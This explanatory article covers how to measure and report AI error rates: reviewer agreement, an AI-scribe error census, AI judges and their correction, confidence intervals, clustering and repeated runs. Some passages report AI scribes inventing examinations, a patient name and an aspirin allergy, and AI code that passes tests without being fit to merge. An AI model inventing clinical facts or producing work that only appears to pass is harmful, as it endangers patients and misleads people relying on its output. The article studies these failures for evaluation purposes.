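In a blind double review, two people judge every output without seeing each other's verdicts. Where possible, they also don't know whether a person or an AI system produced the work. Suppose two accountants review 500 of the tool's outputs, including the reasons given, and each finds errors in 20, with 10 outputs flagged by both. Together they flag 30 outputs and agree that the other 470 are fine.

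They gave the same verdict on 480 of 500 outputs, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But errors are rare, so two people flagging outputs at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each accountant flags 4% of outputs, so by chance they would agree on 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.3% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa describes their agreement better than the raw 96% does, because they agreed on only a third of the outputs that either of them flagged.

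The error rate depends on how the two accountants settle disagreements. If both must call an output an error for it to count, the rate is 2%. If one is enough, it is 6%. A third accountant who rules on the 20 disputed outputs will produce a rate in between. The two could also talk until they agree, although the senior one's view may prevail. Any of these rules is defensible if the director chooses it in advance and reports how often the two agreed before the disputes were settled.

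Written criteria can improve agreement. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. The kappa between two models was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them. The two comparisons used different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the criteria may not explain the whole improvement.

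### A census of three AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note that the doctor signs. In August 2026 Fox and colleagues published a census of errors in notes from three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. They used 142 consultations: 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American appointments, and 40 scenarios they had written themselves. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, and B and C produced one each. One consultation was missing for A and B, so there were 565 notes in total.

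Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of mistake, and the last looked for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 possible errors, and the model kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they reasonably could. A third model decided the cases where they disagreed. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

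Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One note called a patient "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug, when the patient's name was inaudible. Another recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although his answer about allergies was inaudible. That error could lead a hospital to withhold a drug he needed. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would often supply names and dates. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

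Several searches could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings include duplicates. One way of grouping them gives about 265 separate mistakes. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes flagged, since a flagged note counts once however many findings it has.

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the reviewers. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a lenient instruction. The earlier, strict instruction was to reject a candidate whenever it was uncertain. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

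| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction multiplied the number of upheld candidates by more than eight. The share of the same notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Using a panel made little difference to the rate. The panel's two models agreed on 86.2% of all 5,898 candidates, but their kappa was only 0.44 because both rejected most candidates.

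The instruction also affected which kinds of error survived. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the sampled candidates about text in the wrong section, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of them. Of 40 rejected omissions that another model pass examined, the panel had rejected 10 because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A definition of omission has to specify whether a fact in the wrong place counts as missing, because a doctor who checks the allergy list may not find an allergy mentioned only in the patient's history. Rules like this probably help explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the census's findings but between 54% and 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers.

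A hospital should use a strict standard to estimate how often a note could harm a patient and a lenient one to estimate how much editing its doctors will have to do, so neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate. NHS England requires organisations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate, but according to Fox and colleagues it provides no standard for producing one, so a supplier could quote either end of the range.

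The human checks of the census were small. A doctor who is one of the authors upheld 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 of another set. Both also reviewed candidates that the panel had rejected, 13 in total, and judged every one a real error. The strict panel may therefore miss many real errors, or the two reviewers may have accepted almost anything presented to them as an error, since they rejected only one of the 46 items. Including a few deliberately false candidates would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

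The census also doesn't show how scribes perform in a clinic. The consultations were replayed or fed in as transcripts, with no real patients, and nobody measured which errors a doctor would have caught before signing. The study had no doctor-written notes for comparison. The authors work for Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that error rates need careful evaluation. They published their prompts, verdicts and code, but not the scribes' notes, so others can repeat the method. The experiment on instructions is the most convincing part because it compares the same model on the same candidates and doesn't depend on which verdicts are right.

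### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Tests seem to settle these arguments for software, since a program either passes them or doesn't. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with the judgement of people who would have to maintain the code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests that the original human programmers had written. It passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none could be merged (added to the project) without substantial extra work. Even the 4 that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and 3 of them had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, compared with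 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do the average task from scratch. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had a stronger design. It used 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tests. Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Most of the AI solutions had passed the tests.

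The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human solutions. Some disagreement is expected, because the maintainers were reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks, and opinions on code quality differ. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would get 50%. The maintainers' rates were 35 percentage points below the test results before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. On the adjusted figures, roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

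The tests were much better at rejecting bad solutions than at identifying good ones. METR also gave the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid solution to only one of those problems. But among the solutions that passed, they found some that didn't fix the problem, some that broke other code, and some that were merely badly written.

Whether a badly written solution counts as an error depends on the definition. A company that wants a quick script may not care about style, but a project with hundreds of contributors has good reason to. The AI models had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for the much stronger models of late 2026.

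### Validating an AI judge

Accountants are expensive, and the director has thousands of outputs to check. An AI judge can read them all cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. To find out how many, she needs a sample of outputs that the accountants have already judged. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes.

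She should measure sensitivity separately for each category of error. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, each pairing a sound note with a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. The eight designs of AI judge they tested scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

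Omissions are hard for the judge to catch because a missing fact leaves no text to examine. Rewording the question didn't help much, but breaking it into steps did. The judge listed the facts established in the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. The director could similarly replace "Is anything wrong with this decision?" with a list of questions, such as whether there is a purchase order and whether its total matches.

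### Correcting the judge's count

Once she knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, she can correct its count. The judge flags real errors at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and correct outputs at a rate of 1 − specificity:

- flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

- true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

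Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and it checks decisions and reasons on 10,000 invoices and flags 600, or 6%. The estimated true error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. At that rate, there are about 390 real errors, of which the judge caught about 312. The other 288 or so flags were false alarms. Reporting the raw 6% would overstate the tool's error rate by about half.

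Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. METR's division by 0.68 is the special case where maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good solutions and are assumed never to accept a bad one.

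The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests for differences between systems using raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system looks like a real difference.

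If the director can afford to have 400 outputs labelled, she could also do without a judge by picking the outputs at random and counting the errors the accountants find. Lee and colleagues give a condition under which using the labels to calibrate a judge produces a more precise estimate than this count. The invoice judge does not meet it. At a true error rate of 3.9%, the corrected estimate would have about 1.5 times the variance of the accountants' count, even if the judge read an unlimited number of invoices. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition either, although one did on an easier benchmark.

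Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which combines the accountants' results with the judge's. Suppose the accountants find errors in 14 of 400 randomly chosen outputs, or 3.5%. The judge flagged 5% of those 400 but 6% of all 10,000, so the sample probably has a slightly lower error rate than the full set. The method therefore raises the accountants' rate by a fraction of the difference, and the fraction is larger when the judge is better. For this judge the best fraction is about a half, which gives 3.5% + 0.5 × (6% − 5%) = 4%. If the judge were useless, the fraction would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to the accountants' 3.5%.

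Arawjo's software does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare errors, since 15 outputs would usually contain one error or none if the error rate were 4%. He also suggests that a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with human verdicts is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The invoice judge scores about 0.39.

### When the correction fails

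The correction is fragile when the flagged rate is close to the judge's false-alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity. This table shows how the estimate changes with the false-alarm rate when sensitivity is fixed at 80%.

| Judge's false-alarm rate | Estimated true rate if the judge flags 6% | Estimated true rate if the judge flags 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
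| 4% | 2.6% | −0.7% |
| 5% | 1.3% | −2.0% |

An error rate can't be negative, so a negative estimate usually means that the assumed false-alarm rate is too high or that chance has pushed the flagged rate down. The director is unlikely to know the false-alarm rate precisely enough to choose between these rows. If the judge wrongly flags 6 of 200 outputs that the accountants labeled correct, she will estimate the rate at 3%, but a true rate of 2% or 5% could easily have produced the same result. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labels unevenly between correct and incorrect outputs. For this judge, their rule calls for labeling about six correct outputs for every incorrect one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

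The correction also fails if the director measured sensitivity and specificity on material where the judge is better or worse at recognising errors than it is in the outputs she wants to assess. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if errors are simply more common in the labelled set. Suppose most of the errors in her labelled set were misread amounts, of which the judge catches 80%, while the tool's real errors are mostly missing documents, of which the judge catches 30%. With 6% of outputs flagged and 97% specificity, the correction would give an error rate of 3.9% when the true rate was 11.1%. Because AI judges are so much worse at noticing omissions, it is easy to create a mismatch like this by accident.

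Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made the estimate worse. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, so he could check the judges' estimates. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points.

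The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the numerator. Using separate sensitivity and specificity values for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the real lead.

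Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when these values are poor or differ between systems. Applying the same correction to both systems can mislead even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the judge. So if the director uses an AI judge to compare two vendors' tools, she will need the accountants to label outputs from both.

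## Calculating how uncertain an error rate is

Suppose everyone agrees that the tool made 10 errors on the vendor's 500 invoices. It would probably have made a different number of errors on another 500 invoices of the same kinds. Before the finance director relies on the 2% error rate, she needs to know which other error rates could easily have produced the same result.

### Sampling error and the Wilson interval

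Sampling error is the difference between the rate in a sample and the rate in the population that is due only to which cases happened to be selected. If the tool errs on exactly 2% of invoices like these, a random sample of 500 will contain 10 errors on average. About 96% of such samples will contain between 4 and 16 errors, so two honest vendors with identical tools could advertise error rates of 0.8% and 3.2%.

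The director has the opposite problem, because she knows the number of errors and wants the true rate. If the true rate is *p*, the error rates in random samples of *n* cases have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every *p* for which the observed rate falls within that distance. Here it runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. If the true rate were 1.1%, she would expect 5 or 6 errors, and 10 is about the most that chance would plausibly produce. If it were 3.6%, she would expect 18, and 10 is about the fewest.

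Solving for the two ends gives a formula, in which *r* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

- Wilson interval = [*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 errors in 500, this is (0.0238 ± 0.0129) / 1.0077, or about 1.1% to 3.6%. On 40,000 invoices a month just like the vendor's, that would mean between 440 and 1,460 errors.

The 95% means that if many vendors each tested a tool on a fresh random sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval allows only for sampling error, so it doesn't account for bias from a vendor picking easy invoices or using a faulty answer key. If an AI judge counted the errors, the interval also has to allow for the judge's mistakes.

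Misses and wrong holds need separate intervals, each based on only 250 invoices. Five errors in 250 is still 2%, but the interval is 0.9% to 4.6%. Since about 99% of the company's invoices are good, its monthly error total depends almost entirely on the rate of wrong holds. The director knows that rate less precisely than the combined rate.

### Small samples and rare errors

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the normal approximation, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). It gives 0.8% to 3.2% for the invoice tool. The formula calculates the spread from the observed rate, so a sample that has few errors by luck also gets a narrow interval. A sample with no errors gets an interval from 0% to 0%.

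*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy was known. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over systems with every accuracy from 0% to 100%. The approximation does worse when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 2%, about 13% of 100-case samples contain no errors, and the intervals include the true rate only 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Wilson's intervals.

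With 500 cases and a true error rate of 2%, the normal approximation gives an interval that contains the true rate 93% of the time. Nearly all the intervals that miss lie entirely below the true rate, so a buyer misled by one will usually think the vendor's system makes fewer errors than it does.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all error rates as equally likely and then adjusts for the test results. For the invoice tool, the two intervals are almost identical. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws thousands of new samples from the original results, because its intervals are also too narrow for small samples. Arawjo gives the same warning for tests with fewer than 100 cases.

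Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation, but mostly for benchmarks with thousands of questions, where the choice of formula hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for benchmarks of that size, but deliberately don't specify exactly how many questions make it safe. For an error rate, the number of errors matters as well as the number of cases, and 10 is a small number of errors.

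If the tool makes no errors, there is a useful shortcut called the rule of three. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 500 invoices therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 0.6%, and a perfect score on the 250 bad ones puts the bound on misses at 1.2%. To show that the tool misses fewer than 0.1% of bad invoices, the vendor would need about 3,000 of them and not one miss. (This bound leaves the whole 5% risk on one side. The upper end of the Wilson interval for no errors in 500 is slightly higher, at 0.8%.)

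### Invoices from the same supplier

These formulas require the cases to be independent, and invoices from one supplier usually aren't. If the tool misreads the position of the total on a builder's template, it will probably misread it on all the builder's invoices. The twentieth invoice from that builder then adds little to what the first few showed.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are within a group. It is 0 if two invoices from the same supplier are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if the tool gets either all or none of each supplier's invoices right. With *m* invoices from each supplier, the variance of the error rate grows by the design effect:

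- design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose the vendor's 500 invoices came from 25 suppliers, 20 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 500 invoices give as much information as about 500 / 2.9 = 172 independent ones. Using 172 as the sample size in the Wilson formula widens the interval to between 0.7% and 5.4%.

Collecting more invoices from the same suppliers would be a poor way to reduce the uncertainty. With 100 from each of the 25 suppliers, the vendor would have 2,500 invoices, but they would be only as informative as about 229 independent ones. No number of invoices from those suppliers would be more informative than 250 independent ones. Two invoices from each of 250 suppliers would be equivalent to about 455 independent ones.

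If the vendor recorded which supplier sent each invoice, the director can also measure the clustering directly. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a sample rate. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated by adding up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them. The tool's standard error is 0.63 percentage points when the calculation ignores suppliers. The clustered standard error would be 1.96 points if all 10 errors came from one supplier and 0.49 points if they came from 10 different suppliers.

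The adjustment can be just as large on real benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages, and rose by about 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

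*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more uncertain a score becomes when the questions come from too few sources. Qiu had a small language model answer questions from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many versions of each with different details. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 questions and compared the scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the questions came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions of each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% with 10.

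Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Its median intra-cluster correlation was 0.034, compared with about 0.74 for the mathematics templates. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

Differences between sources can't be measured from a test with very few of them, so clustered standard errors tend to be too small. Resampling whole sources doesn't help. When all 40 tasks came from one project, intervals made by resampling projects never contained the true score, because there was no second project to resample. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the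 concentrated sets. On SWE-bench, the public results of 10 earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ for a typical new one, and results from three worked nearly as well. The director could similarly use another tool's results on invoices from many suppliers, although ρ varied about tenfold between systems on SWE-bench.

Two details of the study affect how she should apply the formula. First, sources add uncertainty only if some are missing from the sample. If her company bought from only 25 suppliers and the benchmark included them all, differences between suppliers would add no sampling error. Second, errors can look clustered by source because the sources contain different kinds of case. Much of the difference between software projects disappeared once Qiu allowed for task difficulty. If the tool struggles with certain suppliers mainly because their invoices are handwritten, holding the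 share of handwritten invoices in the sample constant would remove much of the added uncertainty.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes down to which sources of variation an interval should include. A benchmark score can vary because the system answers the same question differently on different runs, and because the benchmark's makers could have chosen other questions. Let *w* be the average variance between runs on the same question, and *b* the variance between questions in the system's chance of being right. With *n* independent questions and *k* runs of each:

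- variance of benchmark accuracy = *w*/*nk*
- variance of generalized accuracy = *b*/*n* + *w*/*nk*

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so *b* does not contribute to the uncertainty. If the invoice tool always gives the same answer for the same invoice, *w* is zero, and the interval of 1.1% to 3.6% for similar invoices comes entirely from *b*.

Extra runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from *w*. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of generalized accuracy by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) to get a steadier score, because that changes the system being tested and can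 increase *b*.

Treating repeated runs as new cases makes an error rate look more certain than it is. If a tool makes the same 10 errors in each of eight runs on 500 invoices, the last seven runs add nothing, and the interval for its error rate is still 1.1% to 3.6%. Counting the runs as 4,000 separate decisions with 80 errors would wrongly narrow the interval to 1.6% to 2.5%.

The NIST publication itself, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, compares the usual averages with generalized linear mixed models, or GLMMs, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model relates the chance *q* of a right answer to two things:

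- log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

The evaluator fits this model to all the systems' answers together, so each system's answers help to estimate how hard every question is. The usual version treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width shows how much the questions vary in difficulty.

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). According to NIST, the GLMMs' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The GLMMs also estimated each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

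The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that questions that are hard for one system are also hard for the others. A new invoice tool that fails on Polish invoices, which its rivals read easily, would break that assumption. Evaluators can check for some of these problems if they have enough data. Arawjo considers GLMMs hard to fit to small samples. With one tool and one run per invoice, the director couldn't tell hard invoices from random slips anyway, so the Wilson interval with a design effect is the better choice for her.

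### Repeated runs of the same case

The GLMMs also showed that tasks with equal average scores can have different patterns of error. The language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. Their results on the table task varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to another, than their results on the argument task.

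Suppose one system has a 90% chance of success on every case, while another always succeeds on nine cases in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have an expected score of 90% on a single run, but over eight runs the first gets only 43% of cases right every time (0.9⁸), while the second gets 90%.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a company can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but can't target failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. For example, if the invoice tool always fails on Polish invoices, a clerk can handle those. However, voting can reduce random errors. If the tool had an independent 2% chance of error on each run, taking the majority decision of three runs would cut its error rate to about 0.12%. Voting doesn't reduce errors that recur on every run, and it can't undo a payment the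 system has already sent.

Random errors are also easier to exploit. A fraudster whose fake invoice has a 2% chance of approval could submit eight slightly different versions and have a 15% chance of getting paid.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. The tasks were 165 general assistant jobs from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer service cases from another called τ-bench. They had excluded 24 of the original 50 airline cases because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of:

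- consistency = (2*s* − 1)²

Here *s* is the share of runs on which the model succeeded. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. That score also covers how well models handle technical faults and reworded instructions, and whether their stated confidence matches their results. The models handled technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. Results still varied between runs with the temperature set to zero, probably in part because tiny rounding differences depend on what else the server is processing.

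Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. But a model that fails every task also gets a perfect consistency score, which may explain part of the pattern. Buyers should therefore look at consistency alongside accuracy. They should also take figures from the published version of the study, since an earlier preprint had an error in its consistency calculation.

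### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark, released in November 2026, that measures repeated success on tasks most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four similar prompts, and 18 models answered each prompt six times. Its strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four runs each, or 16 successes in a row.

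The estimate uses the six runs of each prompt. If a model was right *c* times out of six, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all right is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from *c*. One wrong answer in six therefore cuts the prompt's score from 1 to 5/15, or a third. The score for the family is the product of the scores of its four prompts.

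| Model | Right on one try | Same prompt right 4 times out of 4 | All 16 tries in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on one try become large over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it failed on only some runs.

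GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, was almost as likely to get a prompt right on all four tries as on a single try, so most of its errors must have been on a few prompts that it nearly always failed. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 tries right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Running it several times and taking a vote would therefore barely improve its score.

These percentages are not error rates for easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it at least once, which excluded the easy tasks that models reliably get right. They also kept a family of prompts only if at least three out of four people had solved its first prompt. Individual people answered 90.8% of those first prompts correctly, but nobody tested whether they could succeed 16 times in a row. Refusals also count as failures,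 which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strictest measure by 4.4 percentage points.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

To choose between two tools, the director should run both on the same invoices and compare them case by case. Suppose the first tool makes 10 errors on 500 invoices and a rival makes 20 on the same ones, a difference of 2 percentage points. If she treats the results as two separate samples, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the tools could be equally good.

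But suppose that both tools failed on the same 8 invoices, perhaps because the scans were terrible. Those invoices don't help her choose between the tools, which leaves 2 invoices that only the first tool got wrong and 12 that only the rival got wrong. If the tools were equally good, each of these 14 errors would be equally likely to come from either tool. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then happen only about 1.3% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence for the first tool. If the tools had shared no errors, the split would have been 20 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

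More generally, pairing removes the variation that both systems share:

- variance of the paired difference = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × covariance of the two scores

Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, which arises because systems tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's example with these values gives a reduction of a third, but this seems to be a slip, since his formula gives a half.) To do this, the director needs each tool's result on every invoice, so she should ask vendors for those results as well as their totals. If several invoices come from the same supplier, the differences are clustered too, and the coin-toss calculation will overstate the evidence.

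Bowyer and colleagues found that normal approximations also gave overly narrow intervals for paired comparisons on small samples, and recommend a Bayesian method. Arawjo also prefers paired comparisons, but reports that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong results gets worse beyond about 125 cases. For a few hundred invoices, the coin-toss calculation is simpler and doesn't need a large-sample approximation.

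### How many cases to check

The number of cases needed depends on how narrow an interval the decision requires. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for a tool that errs on 2% of the invoices checked. The third column assumes 20 invoices from each supplier and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Invoices checked | Interval if independent | Interval with 20 per supplier | Upper bound if there are no errors and all are independent |
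|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.3% to 13.4% | 3% |
| 500 | 1.1% to 3.6% | 0.7% to 5.4% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 1.0% to 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 1.5% to 2.7% | 1.2% to 3.3% | 0.15% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 1.4% to 2.8% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 1.6% to 2.5% | 0.03% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many invoices. If the director would reject any tool with an error rate above 5%, 500 independent invoices are enough for her to accept this one, but 500 invoices from 25 suppliers are not quite enough. If her limit is 2.5%, she needs several thousand.

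The same numbers apply separately to each kind of error. To get 500 bad invoices by random sampling, she would have to check about 50,000, so drawing them separately from the company's records takes much less work.

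## Estimating the live error rate before deployment

The company processes 40,000 invoices a month, and 10,000 of them are of kinds that the vendor's benchmark didn't contain. No confidence interval computed from the benchmark accounts for errors on those invoices. The director doesn't know the tool's error rate on them, but it must be between 0% and 100%, so this 25% of the work adds between 0 and 25 percentage points to the live error rate. The other 75% is typed English invoices, on which the tool had a 2% error rate in the benchmark, so they add 0.75 × 2% = 1.5 points. The benchmark therefore shows only that the live error rate is between 1.5% and 26.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

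### Reweighting by kind of case

The limits are tighter if the benchmark covers more of the work and the vendor reports errors separately for each kind of case. The live error rate is a weighted sum:

- live error rate = sum over kinds of (share of live cases × error rate for that kind)

Suppose the vendor had instead tested 400 electronic invoices, with 2 errors, and 100 scanned ones, with 8. Suppose also that 40% of the company's invoices were electronic, 50% were scanned and 10% were handwritten, a kind the vendor never tested.

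| Kind of invoice | Benchmark errors | Error rate | Share of live invoices | Contribution to live error rate |
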